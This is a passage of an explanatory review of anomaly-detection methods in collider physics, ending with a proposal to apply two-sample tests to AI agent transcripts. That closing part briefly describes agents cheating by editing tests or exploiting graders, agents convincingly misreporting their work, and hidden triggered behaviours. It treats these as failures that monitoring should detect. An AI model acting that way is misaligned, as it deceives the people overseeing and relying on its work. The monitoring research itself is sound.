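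Hallin and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a tenth of the pair's mass to two of the features. CWoLa Hunting stopped working, because the classifier could now tell the signal region from the sidebands by mass alone. CATHODE's best improvement fell from 14 to around 10. Part of that loss came from the change blurring the signal, which made the idealized detector worse too. CATHODE kept working because its synthetic events had nearly the same dependence on mass as the real background. According to *Accurate and robust methods for direct background estimation in resonant anomaly detection* (2024), CATHODE's features can depend on the mass as long as their distribution changes smoothly with it.

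Physicists can also correct the sidebands directly. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes adapting CWoLa Hunting to search real collision data. CMS left momentum out of the features, but the remaining features were still weakly related to it. The analysts therefore weighted the jets during training so that the momentum distributions in the signal region and the sidebands matched. In simulated background, the mass distribution of the selected events was badly distorted without this correction but fell smoothly with it. Checking each feature separately for a relation to mass is not enough, because a neural network may be able to infer the mass from several features that each reveal little about it.

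Chance can also produce false bumps. A flexible classifier may memorize accidental patterns in its training data, such as a cluster of events in the window that happen to have similar jets. If analysts then apply it to the same events, it selects that cluster and turns noise into a bump. CWoLa Hunting uses folds to guard against this. An accidental pattern in one fold should not recur in another, so memorizing it does not help a classifier on new events. CMS rotated five folds, so that every event was available for the final count but no classifier selected events from its own training data. Folds do not remove every effect of chance, and analysts still have to allow for the training when they calculate the significance.

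### Too little signal to learn from

The proof also assumes unlimited data. In a real search, the classifier can only learn what the signal looks like if the signal stands out from random variation in the training sample.

Suppose the 40,000 background events in a window are divided into 100 cells by their features, with about 400 events in each, and the comparison sample is large enough to predict the average counts accurately. Chance moves the count in a cell by about 20. If 100 signal events all fall in one cell, that cell is 5 sigma above its prediction and the classifier can learn to favor it. If only 30 fall in it, the cell is 1.5 sigma high, and six or seven other cells will probably be at least that high by chance. The classifier can't tell which of them contains the signal, so most of what it learns is noise. Adding features makes this worse because it creates more cells where chance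 differences can appear.

*Boosting mono-jet searches with model-agnostic machine learning* (2022) explains that with no signal, the classifier "has to fail because the task is impossible." This failure is fairly harmless if the analysts have prevented false bumps. The scores are meaningless, so the cutoff keeps a more or less random set of events and the mass curve stays smooth. But a small real signal can lead to the same outcome.

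Hallin and colleagues reduced the amount of signal in their test data to find where learning fails. When the signal was below about 0.25% of the background in the window, or roughly 300 events, none of the methods that work without labels reached 3 sigma. The idealized detector failed there too, so a better model of the background would not have helped.

That percentage is specific to their test. Whether a classifier can find a signal also depends on the number of signal events, the number of features and how distinctive the signal is. The windows in the CMS search ranged from about 4.5 million events at low mass to about 1,300 at high mass. A signal of 0.25% would be about 11,000 events in the largest window but only three in the smallest, too few for any classifier to learn a pattern from.

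For the same reason, the sensitivity of a weakly supervised search depends on how much signal is in the data. Its classifier gets better as the signal gets larger, whereas an outlier detector gives an event the same score however many similar events there are. To measure how sensitivity changed, CMS added different numbers of simulated signal events to the real data and retrained its classifiers each time. The share of signal events that passed CATHODE's cutoff rose with the number added. Results also varied with which signal events were added, so the analysts repeated each test five times and averaged the results.

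### Enriching the sample first

Raising the fraction of signal before training is one way to help the classifier. *Tag N' Train* (Amram and Mantilla Suarez, 2020) does this for signals in which both jets are unusual. An autoencoder first scores how unusual each jet is. The second jets from the 20% of events with the strangest first jets form a signal-rich sample, and the second jets from the 40% with the most ordinary first jets form a background-rich sample. A classifier learns to tell the two samples apart, and the procedure then runs again with the jets' roles exchanged.

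The autoencoder can be quite poor, because it only has to make one sample somewhat richer in signal than the other. In a simulated dataset with 0.3% signal, selecting on the autoencoder's score raised the fraction to 1%, selecting a window around the right mass raised it to 1.5%, and doing both raised it to 5%. By the formula for the ratio of two mixtures, an event with L = 50 is about 3.4 times as common in a sample with 5% signal as in pure background, compared with 1.15 times when the fraction is 0.3%.

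Tag N' Train uses one jet to select the sample and the other to train the classifier, because a classifier trained on the jet used for selection could learn to reproduce the autoencoder's scores. The method therefore needs the two jets to be unrelated in background events. If strange first jets tended to come with strange second jets in those events, the two background samples would differ and the classifier would learn that difference. The researchers found that a small correlation is tolerable if it makes the samples differ less than the signal does. The method also loses some generality, because it is much less effective at finding a particle that produces one strange jet and one ordinary jet.

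### Beyond pairs of jets

Most of this work concerns particles that decay into two jets, but the principle applies more broadly. According to *Extending the Bump Hunt with Machine Learning* (2019), CWoLa Hunting needs one variable in which the background is smooth and the signal forms a bump, along with other features that might distinguish signal from background. Recent studies have looked for such variables in other kinds of collisions.

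In *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection in Events with a Higgs Boson*, Cheng, Demers and colleagues (2025) look for new physics that produces a Higgs boson along with something else, in events where the Higgs decays into two photons. The mass of the Higgs is known, so they can fix the window at 120 to 130 GeV instead of scanning for the right place. But ordinary Higgs bosons also form a bump there, and the sidebands contain none to learn from. The researchers therefore use a flow trained on the sidebands to generate the smooth part of the background sample, and a conventional simulation to supply the ordinary Higgs events.

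The researchers also had to handle missing measurements, because many events have fewer than two jets. They set the missing jet features to zero, but flows have trouble reproducing the resulting spikes in the data, and a classifier could use the mistakes to tell real events from synthetic ones. So they first compressed the nine features into four smoother numbers with a variational autoencoder. They also limited the classifier to at most 50 shallow decision trees so that it could not learn minor flaws in the synthetic sample. On data with no signal, it did no better than guessing, as it should. However, the ordinary Higgs events in the test data came from the same simulation as those in the background sample, and a real search would not have such a close match.

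*Towards anomaly detection searches for new physics signatures including Higgs bosons* (Cheng, Gonski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the autoencoder tended to ignore electrons, muons and jets from bottom quarks when compressing the data. These are rare in its sideband training data, so it could restore typical events well without them. The method was therefore insensitive to some new particles that produce them. The paper introduces two new ways of compressing the data and tests the method on many more kinds of signal. For a wide variety of these, the method matched or beat the best individual selection in an example search that used conventional cutoffs. All of these results are from simulation.

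Another approach is to describe the whole event, so that the number of jets no longer matters. *Anomaly detection for multijet scenarios* (Kasieczka, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Brennan and colleagues, who used CATHODE with such event-level features to look for particles that decay into muons or taus amid many other particles. Kasieczka and colleagues look for particles that decay into two, three or four jets. The mass of the two leading jets forms a bump only for two-jet decays, because for the others it leaves out part of the energy. The mass of the whole event includes so many stray particles that the bump becomes very broad. The researchers therefore remove low-energy stray particles and calculate the mass of what remains. A single window from 3 to 4 TeV then captures about 80% of the signal, however many jets there are. They tuned the removal step on two example signals,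 so it was not entirely independent of a signal model.

They then applied CATHODE with five event-level features. The table gives the number of signal events needed for a 3 sigma excess in a dataset with about a million background events.

| Signal | Mass window alone | With CATHODE | With a perfect background sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jets, each from one quark | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| Two jets, one containing a pair of top quarks | 1,900 | 1,200 | 900 |
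| Three jets from gluons | 1,900 | 1,700 | 800 |
| Four jets, from two intermediate particles of 1 TeV each | 1,900 | 400 | 500 |

CATHODE reduced the number of signal events needed by almost 80% for the four-jet signal but did not help with the plainest two-jet signal, perhaps because most of the background also consists of pairs of plain jets. A perfect background sample would have done better on the two-jet and three-jet signals, so the synthetic background limited performance there. The small advantage over the perfect sample in the last row is probably chance. On a separate two-jet signal, reaching the same significance took more signal events with the general-purpose features than with features designed for pairs of jets.

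*Quirk SUEP* (2025) extends CATHODE to signals that spread their energy over many low-energy particles. *Boosting mono-jet searches with model-agnostic machine learning* compares a signal region with a control region, where analysts expect a smaller fraction of signal, instead of looking for a mass bump. Analysts can use this method wherever they can define two such regions, but the background must still be alike in both, and they have no smooth mass curve to check the result against.

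Kasieczka and colleagues also tested a particle that decays sometimes into two jets and sometimes into three. The combined significance was close to the larger of the two separate values, although one might expect the evidence from the two decays to add up. Adding more of the second decay helped only once it was dominant. They left the explanation to future work.

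## What have these searches found, and how much sensitivity do they give up?

No model-agnostic search has yet discovered a new particle. Physicists can measure a search's sensitivity by adding simulated signals to the data and checking how large a signal must be before the search finds it. Machine-learning searches can detect some signals several times smaller than a plain bump hunt can, but they are less sensitive to others. A search designed for a particular signal is usually more sensitive to it than the machine-learning searches are.

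### Comparing everything with simulation

In the first model-agnostic searches, which did not use machine learning, physicists sorted events by what came out of the collision (say, two muons and a jet), simulated what the Standard Model predicts for each category, and looked for mismatches. Before the LHC, the H1 experiment at the HERA collider in Hamburg and the DØ and CDF experiments at the Tevatron near Chicago ran searches of this kind. CDF used a program called Vista to compare the bulk of the data with simulation, and another called Sleuth to look for excesses among the most energetic events. CMS later built a similar program called MUSiC. None of these searches led to the discovery of a new particle.

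*A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2018) describes a general search by ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC. The analysts sorted events from 2015 into more than 700 classes by the number and type of particles and jets, so an event with seven muons and nothing else would have had its own class. In each class, a program scanned quantities such as the total mass of everything in the event and picked out the range where the number of events differed most from the simulation. It tested more than 100,000 ranges and found no significant deviation.

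The accuracy of their simulations limited these searches. Simulations are poor at predicting how often a detector mistakes a jet for an electron, so ATLAS left out classes where these mistakes dominate, such as one electron plus one jet. In other classes, uncertainty in the prediction can hide a signal. Suppose a simulation predicts 10,000 events, give or take 10%. If the prediction were exact, an excess of 500 events would be 5 sigma, because the count typically varies by only about 100 by chance. But the prediction could easily be off by 1,000, so the excess is only about half a sigma. Collecting more data would not help unless the simulation also improved.

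The older searches also compared only a few quantities at a time, so they could miss a signal visible only in a combination of several. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* points out that the number of cells to compare grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Dividing six quantities into ten ranges each gives a million cells, most of them nearly empty. Most newer searches avoid both problems by concentrating on one kind of event, estimating its background from real data, and using machine learning to combine many measurements.

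### Several methods on one dataset

*Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) applied five such methods to the same data. It searched for a heavy particle, with a mass between 1.8 and 6 TeV, that decays into two lighter particles, each of which produces one jet with an unusual internal structure. The data, collected from 2016 to 2018, amounted to 138 inverse femtobarns, which means that a process with a rate, or cross section, of 1 femtobarn would have happened about 138 times.

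Three of the methods, CWoLa Hunting, Tag N' Train and CATHODE, use weak supervision. CMS ran two versions of CATHODE, one with extra information about bottom quarks. The fourth method was a variational autoencoder trained on ordinary jets. The last, QUAK, is a compromise between a model-agnostic search and a conventional one. Its networks learn what simulated background and a range of simulated signals look like, and it favors events that resemble the signals and not the background.

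Each method kept only the events with the highest anomaly scores, and the analysts then looked for a bump in the mass of the two jets. CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train kept 1% of events at low masses and up to 5% at high masses, where there is less background to remove. The autoencoder kept 10%. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) simplifies the share kept to 1%.

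| Method | Largest local excess | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| CATHODE with bottom-quark information | 2.9 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| QUAK | 2.6 sigma | 4.7 TeV |
| Autoencoder | 2.3 sigma | 4.9 TeV |
| CATHODE | 2.2 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| Tag N' Train and CWoLa Hunting | None above 1.5 sigma | – |

None of these excesses is good evidence of a new particle. At a single mass chosen in advance, chance alone would produce an excess of at least 2.9 sigma about 1 time in 500, but CMS tested more than 40 masses with six selections, which made a chance excess of that size more likely somewhere in the search. The two CATHODE excesses at 2.3 TeV don't confirm each other, because both versions of CATHODE used the same data and most of the same measurements.

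To find out what they could have discovered, the analysts added simulated signals of various sizes to the data and repeated the whole procedure, including the training. They compared the results with an inclusive search, a bump hunt on the same events without any selection on jet structure. In the best case, where each jet contained the debris of two top quarks, they could have made a 5 sigma discovery with a signal 6.4 times smaller than the inclusive search needed.

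Sensitivity improved less for other signals, and for some it got worse. The next table compares the smallest signals the searches were expected to rule out. A value of 2 means the best anomaly detection method could rule out a signal half as large as the smallest one the inclusive search could rule out, and a value below 1 means it did worse than the inclusive search.

| Signal | Heavy particle of 3 TeV | Heavy particle of 5 TeV |
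|---|---|---|
| Two top quarks in each jet | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Two lighter particles of 400 GeV, each decaying to two quarks | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| The same, at 170 GeV | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The same, at 25 GeV | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One ordinary jet, and one from a particle of 80 GeV | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A 25 GeV particle moves so fast that its two quarks travel in almost the same direction, and the jet looks as if it came from a single quark. In the last row, one of the two jets does come from a single quark. The best anomaly detection method did worse than the inclusive search on 7 of the 22 signals that CMS tabulated at 3 TeV and 11 of the 21 at 5 TeV. CMS picked these signals to cover a range of jet structures, so we can't infer from these proportions how likely the methods are to miss a real particle.

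The largest gains in the table, 7.1 and 4.2, also somewhat overstate how well an open search would do. Both come from the autoencoder, for which CMS divided the events into three bands of anomaly score. This works when setting a limit on a known signal, because the analysts know how much of it to expect in each band, but it isn't possible in an open search.

### When a selection makes things worse

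A selection can also reduce sensitivity. In the gain formula from the bump hunt, ε_s/√ε_b, ε_s is the fraction of signal the selection keeps and ε_b is the fraction of background it keeps. The selection helps only if ε_s is larger than √ε_b. If it keeps 1% of the background, it has to keep more than 10% of the signal, and if it keeps 10% of the background, it has to keep more than 32% of the signal.

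When CMS added a large signal to the data, the weakly supervised classifiers kept 20% to 50% of it and 1% of the background, which multiplies the significance by 2 to 5. When the added signal was too small to learn from, the classifiers picked events more or less at random and kept no larger a fraction of the signal than of the background. Keeping 1% of both multiplies the significance by 0.01/√0.01 = 0.1, which would reduce a 2 sigma excess to 0.2 sigma. A weakly supervised search can therefore erase a hint of a signal that the inclusive search would have shown, which is a good reason to run both.

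The formula is only a rough guide, because it ignores uncertainty in the background curve and breaks down when few events remain. It also applies to counts of agent sessions. A filter that passes 1% of normal sessions makes a rise in a type of failure easier to detect only if it passes more than 10% of those failures.

### The ATLAS searches

*Dijet resonance search with weak supervision* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) describes the first weakly supervised search for new particles. The search used CWoLa Hunting with only two measurements, the masses of the two jets. The largest local excess was 3.0 sigma, near 2.5 TeV, but the results from all the mass windows together were consistent with background at the 1.5 sigma level.

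For some masses, this search was up to ten times more sensitive than the ATLAS inclusive search. Machine learning explains only part of this gain, because the inclusive search also used narrower jets, which miss part of the debris when the two lighter particles are fairly heavy. The CMS comparison is fairer because both of its searches used the same jets. The ATLAS network also failed to learn some signals, such as a 5 TeV particle decaying into two 80 GeV particles, and for these its limits were weaker than those of earlier searches. A similar CMS classifier that used only jet masses did not reach 3 sigma on either of two test signals.

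A follow-up, *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025), added measurements of jet structure and used SALAD and CURTAINs to build the background sample. The largest local excesses were 1.24 sigma with SALAD and 1.26 sigma with CURTAINs. The analysts also added simulated signals large enough to give 3 sigma using the jet-pair mass alone, and the full method gave more than 3 sigma for most of them. Adding a measure of three-pronged structure did not clearly help, even for signals with three-pronged jets. The limits were stricter than those from the inclusive search when the lighter particles were heavy enough to produce wide jets, and slightly weaker otherwise.

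ATLAS has also tried outlier detection on whole events. *New Physics Searches at the LHC through Event-based Anomaly Detection* (Islam, Chekanov and Luongo, 2025) summarizes a search in which an autoencoder took 1,287 numbers per event as input, and analysts then looked for bumps in the distributions of nine kinds of mass. The largest local excesses were 2.9 and 2.8 sigma, which is consistent with chance for a search that broad. Below 1 TeV, the limits were two to three times stronger than those of earlier inclusive searches.

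The most recent ATLAS example is *Search for Beyond the Standard Model physics with anomaly detection* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025), which looked at events with at least four electrons or muons. These are so rare that the data from 2015 to 2018 contained only about 4,200 of them, too few to train on, so the analysts went back to simulated background and trained normalizing flows on it. Relying on simulation was less of a problem than in the older searches, because the small number of events limited the search far more than errors in the simulation did. Including every known source of systematic error weakened the expected limits by at most 12%. The largest excesses were 2 sigma, in two separate regions, and the global significance was 0.90 sigma.

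### Competing with a search that knows its target

The four-lepton search set stricter limits on vector-like leptons, which are hypothetical heavy relatives of the electron and muon, than the four-lepton part of an earlier ATLAS search designed for them. That earlier analysis only counted events. However, a dedicated search for winos, particles predicted by the theory of supersymmetry, set stricter limits than the four-lepton search. Both comparisons are biased in favor of anomaly detection, because ATLAS made them with a second version of its analysis that divided the events more finely and tested for each named signal in turn.

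The only signal in the CMS search that an earlier dedicated search had covered was a particle decaying into three W bosons. The dedicated search set "significantly more stringent" limits on it than any of the anomaly detection methods did. Vami calls the sensitivity lost by searching more generally "measurable but modest", but the loss depends on the signal and on how good the dedicated search is. As one indication of how much prior knowledge helps, QUAK's sensitivity to a signal fell by about 30% when CMS removed that signal from its training examples.

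A dedicated search has this advantage only if its designers guessed the signal correctly. A conventional CMS selection for jets with two prongs improved on the inclusive search when the signal had two-pronged jets, but was much worse than no selection when the jets had three prongs. The ATLAS search for pairs of W or Z bosons beat the first weakly supervised search when the lighter particles had about the mass of a W or Z, but had no sensitivity to other masses. For particles that decay into Higgs bosons, Islam and colleagues report that classifiers trained on labeled examples generally did best when the signal matched those examples, while anomaly detection did better when the signal differed a lot from them.

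### Why one method is not enough

A better test can't avoid the loss of sensitivity that comes with searching for every kind of anomaly. Janssen's theorem limits a test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real departure from the background. Roughly, any test with a fixed false positive rate has good power against departures in only a limited number of directions. Against departures in all other directions, its power is barely higher than its false positive rate, so an alarm is almost as likely without the departure as with it.

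In an invented example, a signal would produce an excess of 3 sigma on average in one place, but analysts don't know where. They accept a 1% chance of a false alarm in the whole search. The more places they check, the higher they must set the threshold in each, which makes them less likely to detect the signal.

| Independent places checked | Threshold in each place | Chance of detecting the signal |
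|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right one) | 2.3 sigma | 75% |
| 100 | 3.7 sigma | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 sigma | 0.5% |

A search that covers a million places is more likely to raise a false alarm than to detect the signal. Analysts therefore have to focus on some departures and neglect others. Amram and colleagues recommend running several methods with different assumptions, which makes it less likely that all of them miss the same departure.

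The CMS results support this advice. Of the 22 signals at 3 TeV, CATHODE gave the best expected limit for nine, Tag N' Train for six, the autoencoder for three, and CWoLa Hunting and QUAK for two each. An analyst who used only CATHODE would not have had the best method for the other 13. Each extra method adds another chance of a false alarm, but using a few raises the detection threshold only modestly. In the invented example, the threshold rises from 2.3 sigma for one test to 2.9 sigma for six independent tests. Adding a method is worthwhile if it can detect signals half the size of those the others can detect. Many nearly identical methods would add little, because they would miss the same signals.

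### What to conclude from finding nothing

These results can be read as evidence that certain particles are absent or very rare. For the 3 TeV particle that puts two top quarks in each jet, CMS set an upper limit of 3.2 femtobarns at 95% confidence, which corresponds to about 440 such particles in 138 inverse femtobarns of data. For the 3 TeV particle that produces one ordinary jet and one jet from an 80 GeV particle, the limit was 76 femtobarns, so about 10,000 of them could have been in the data without these methods ruling them out.

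Such limits apply only to the signals that the analysts tested. To extend them to a new theory, someone has to work out how many of its events the search would have selected. This is fairly easy for the ATLAS autoencoder, and Islam and colleagues describe a web tool, ADFilter, that scores simulated events with the same trained network. It is much harder for weak supervision. The selection changes with the signal in the data, so the analysts have to retrain the classifiers for every new signal and at every signal size.

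The results can also be read as a sign that the methods are still unproven, since a search may find nothing either because its method is poor or because there is nothing to find. The evidence that these methods work comes from simulated signals and from a test in which CMS recovered the top quark without using labels. In both cases, the physicists already knew what they were looking for. They also used some of that knowledge to design the searches. CMS chose CATHODE's measure of jet structure because it performed best on the signals under study, and ATLAS selected its measures in a similar way. The reported sensitivities may therefore be too optimistic for a particle that looks nothing like the test signals.

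Conventional searches have also found nothing new since the Higgs boson, so the lack of a discovery is only a weak argument against model-agnostic searches in particular.

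## Can two sets of agent transcripts reveal a failure that nobody has labelled?

Weak supervision needs two samples with the same background but different fractions of signal. A collider search gets them from a window of mass and its sidebands. Transcripts have no equivalent of mass, and Amram and colleagues note that there is no general procedure for building the samples, so each field has to find its own. Astronomers have used similar methods to look for streams of stars. Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a CWoLa classifier on agent transcripts, so this use is an untested proposal. Still, several pairs of samples look plausible, and researchers have tested other ways of comparing two language models.

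### Where the two samples could come from

The table lists four candidates. One involves a grader, a program that scores an agent's work. A grader is exploitable if the agent can get a high score without doing the task, for example by editing the tests.

| Pair of samples | Why the failure rate might differ | What else might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions before and after a model update | The update may have introduced the failure | Users, tasks and tools, which change from week to week; the new model's style and session length |
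| Two models on identical tasks | Different training may have produced different faults | Style, session length, favorite tools, general ability |
| One model on tasks with and without an exploitable grader | The agent has more opportunity to cheat | The kind of task; the grader's own files and messages, which appear in the transcript |
| A user's sessions just before and just after a complaint | The failure may have provoked the complaint | The stage of the project, the length of the sessions, the wording of the user's requests |

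The before-and-after pair is the easiest to collect because a company may already have the transcripts, but the two sets can differ in almost every way. Running both models on identical tasks removes the differences in tasks and users. The models will still differ in habits, such as how long their explanations are or which tool they use to search files, and a classifier could separate the samples by these habits alone. Physicists have less of this problem because the same physical processes produce the background in the window and in the sidebands.

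The two sets in the grader pair probably have the most similar backgrounds, because the same model produces both. A team could run one set of tasks and repair the grader in a randomly chosen half of the runs. It would have to hide the grader's text from the classifier, which could otherwise just learn to recognize the repaired version. Like a bump hunt, this comparison requires a guess about where the signal is concentrated. It might reveal an unfamiliar way of cheating, but it would miss a failure unrelated to grading, which would be equally common in both halves.

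Users can only complain about what they notice, so an agent that convincingly misreports its work may never prompt a complaint. If nobody fixes the problem after the complaint, the later sessions will contain it too.

Two models from the same company may have learned the same fault from similar training data, in which case comparing their transcripts would miss it. A team that compared several kinds of pairs would be more likely to find it.

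### How a change in tasks can hide a failure

Suppose a company runs two coding agents, A and B, on 10,000 tasks each. A new failure affects 1% of A's sessions and 0.1% of B's, or 100 and 10 sessions. As in the earlier example, the failure makes the agent skip a software test, and 2% of normal sessions skip one as well. A therefore skips a test in 298 sessions and B in 210. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about √(298 + 210) = 22.5, so the difference of 88 is 3.9 sigma.

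Now suppose the tasks differed slightly, with database migrations making up 4% of A's tasks but only 2% of B's. Migrations would then be twice as common in A's sample as in B's, while skipped tests would be only 1.4 times as common. A perfect classifier would rank the migrations above most of the skipped tests, so most of the top few hundred transcripts would be migrations.

A change in tasks can also look like a failure. Suppose both agents skip the test in 20% of projects where testing is slow, and never skip it elsewhere. If slow projects make up 15% of A's tasks and 10% of B's, A will skip 300 tests and B will skip 200, although neither agent has a new fault. These counts are almost the same as in the real failure.

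Analysts can correct for differences in tasks, but only for those they have measured. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes tests that weight each item by how common its circumstances are in one sample relative to the other. Here, each of B's sessions on a slow project would count as 15/10 = 1.5 sessions, which would raise B's total to 300 and remove the false difference.

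Giving both agents the same tasks in the same week is simpler, and it also removes any drift in normal behavior. Physicists can't do this, because they can't repeat a collision with the new particle left out. Using identical tasks can also reduce noise. If slow testing causes most ordinary skips, both agents will tend to skip on the same tasks, and an analyst can ignore every task on which they did the same thing. At best, all the ordinary skips would cancel, leaving about 100 tasks on which only A skipped the test and 10 on which only B did. The difference would then be 8.6 sigma instead of 3.9. However, some tasks are hard to repeat, such as those that depended on a live website or a user's replies.

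### Is there any difference at all?

A classifier ranks transcripts, but analysts also need a two-sample test to tell them whether the samples differ by more than chance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out a version that uses a classifier:

1. Label every item with the sample it came from.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
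4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare this with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two samples come from the same distribution, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart approximately follows a bell curve centered on 50% with a variance of 1/(4n), where n is the number of test items, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). With 10,000 test transcripts, the standard deviation is half a percentage point.

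Accuracy is a poor test statistic for a rare failure. Suppose the company uses half of its 20,000 transcripts for testing, and the classifier has learned to recognize the failure perfectly but can only guess about normal sessions. The test part contains about 55 failures, 50 from A and 5 from B. The classifier assigns all 55 to A, which is correct for 50 of them, and it labels about half of the other 9,945 transcripts correctly. Its accuracy is therefore 50.2%, less than half a standard deviation above guessing. But comparing the 50 recognized failures from A with the 5 from B gives a difference of 6 standard deviations. Analysts should therefore compare how many high-scoring transcripts come from each sample, much as physicists count the events that pass a cutoff.

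A permutation test turns any such statistic into a p-value. The analyst shuffles the labels showing which sample each transcript came from, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one. Amram and colleagues explain that this controls the false positive rate for samples of any size, as long as the analyst fixes the settings in advance and the items are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the distribution if there were no signal.

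Transcripts can easily break the second condition. If one user contributed 300 nearly identical sessions to A's sample and none to B's, shuffling them one at a time would split them between the two samples and make an ordinary difference look very surprising. The analyst would have to move all 300 together. If both agents did the same tasks, the natural choice is to swap their labels within each task. Very small p-values also require many shuffles. A thousand shuffles can't establish a p-value much below 0.001, or about 3 sigma, and 5 sigma would take millions.

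### Learning the difference directly

The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) is a two-sample test that physicists designed for collider data. It compares the data with a reference sample, which represents the background. A neural network learns a function, f(z), that converts one into the other:

n_data(z) ≈ e^(f(z)) · n_ref(z)

Here n is the expected number of items with measurements z, so the test can detect a change in the total as well as in the proportions. The function f is the logarithm of the ratio of data to reference. It is near zero where the two agree and positive where the data contain too many items. NPLM then combines its values into a test statistic:

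t = 2 [Σ_data f(z) − Σ_ref w (e^(f(z)) − 1)]

The weight w scales the reference sample to the number of items expected in the data. The first sum grows when f is high for items in the data. The second grows when f is high for items in the reference, which stops the network from making f large everywhere. Training adjusts f to make t as large as possible. The resulting t is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with the learned description in place of a signal model.

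In the opening example, the reference predicts 200 sessions with a skipped test and the data contain 270. If f is zero for all other sessions, its best value for the sessions with a skipped test is log(270/200) = 0.30, which gives t = 2 × (270 × 0.30 − 70) = 22. For a single count, the significance is approximately the square root of t, which here is 4.7 sigma.

A flexible network can also fit chance patterns, so t will usually be well above zero even without a signal. In *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine*, D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2021) used a small network with 13 adjustable numbers on simulated data. They tuned it until the values of t from background alone followed a chi-squared distribution with 13 degrees of freedom, which has an average of 13. A t of 22 would be 4.7 sigma for one count chosen in advance, but because this network can fit many patterns, chance produces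 a t of 22 or more about 5% of the time.

The standard curve may be unreliable. *Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit* (2026) argues that the conditions of the theorem behind it are unlikely to hold for a neural network. Physicists can avoid relying on the curve by running the whole procedure on many artificial background-only datasets. The original NPLM method trains and evaluates the network on the same events, and earlier researchers found that splitting the data in half instead loses as much power as discarding half of it. The paper's version rotates which fold is held out for evaluation, so every event is used for both fitting and evaluation.

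NPLM could be useful for monitoring agents partly because it can show where two samples differ. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (2025) points out that the trained network can also score individual items, so a reviewer could start with the highest-scoring transcripts. *Robust resonant anomaly detection with NPLM* (2025) says the reference sample should be larger than the data. A company could arrange this by running a trusted older model several times on each task. But Amram and colleagues judge that NPLM currently works best with a fairly small number of measurements, so someone would first have to reduce each transcript to a few numbers. Physicists are also still working to apply NPLM to real LHC data.

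### When the reference is wrong

D'Agnolo and colleagues extended NPLM to allow for known errors in the reference. They represent each source of error, such as a slight miscalibration of the detector's energy scale, by an unknown number called a nuisance parameter, ν. Separate measurements limit its plausible values. The physicists simulate background at several values of ν and train networks to learn how the distribution changes with it. The test statistic then has two parts:

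t = τ − Δ

τ measures how much better the description fits the data when both the network and ν can adjust, and Δ measures the improvement when only ν can adjust. Suppose that the energy scale is slightly off and there is no new particle. The data differ from the reference, so τ is large, but a change in ν explains most of the difference, so Δ is large too. If τ is 40 and Δ is 28, t is 12, which is typical of background for the 13-parameter network. D'Agnolo and colleagues found this cancellation in simulated data. When they moved ν away from its assumed value, τ rose well above its normal range, but t still followed the expected curve.

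For agents, ν could be the share of projects with slow testing. A team could learn how transcripts change with that share and let the test adjust for it. The method covers only the sources of error that the team lists, and it would miss a real failure that looked exactly like a change in the mix of tasks. A new model's style is harder to adjust for, because someone would need to know in advance how a harmless change of style affects transcripts.

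### Tests that compare language models

Researchers have developed two-sample tests for language models mainly to check whether a provider has quietly altered or replaced a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a provider's responses with responses from a trusted copy, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

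The test measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both samples come from the same model, responses are about as similar to those in the other sample as to those in their own, so the MMD is close to zero. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed or watermarked models. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

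The test also had a better than even chance of detecting a model trained for just one pass on 1,000 new examples. It worked even when the new examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This sensitivity makes it less useful for finding failures, because almost any update, including a harmless one, will trigger it.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares two models on one behavior at a time, such as how toxic their responses are. The audit makes a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, starting with a stake of 1. After each prompt, it multiplies the stake by a factor that depends on the scores of the old and new models' responses. A small network sets this factor and learns from earlier prompts how to bet. If the behavior hasn't changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance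 that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check the stake after every prompt and report a change as soon as it reaches 20, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. If every bet multiplied the stake by 1.05, it would pass 20 after 62 prompts.

Richter and colleagues tried the audit on models whose safety training they had removed. It detected almost 80% of even the least changed versions within 2,000 responses, with a false alarm rate below 5%. But someone has to choose the behavior score first, so the audit can't test for a failure that nobody has described. The researchers also say they did not design it to find very isolated changes, such as a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger.

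Several newer tests need very little output. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of simple text features. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to the first token of its response, and calculates a p-value with a permutation test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the model's randomness until it picks only among tokens tied for most probable, then checks whether one version produces a token that the other never does. These tests are good at detecting that a model has changed, but they show little about what it now does differently.

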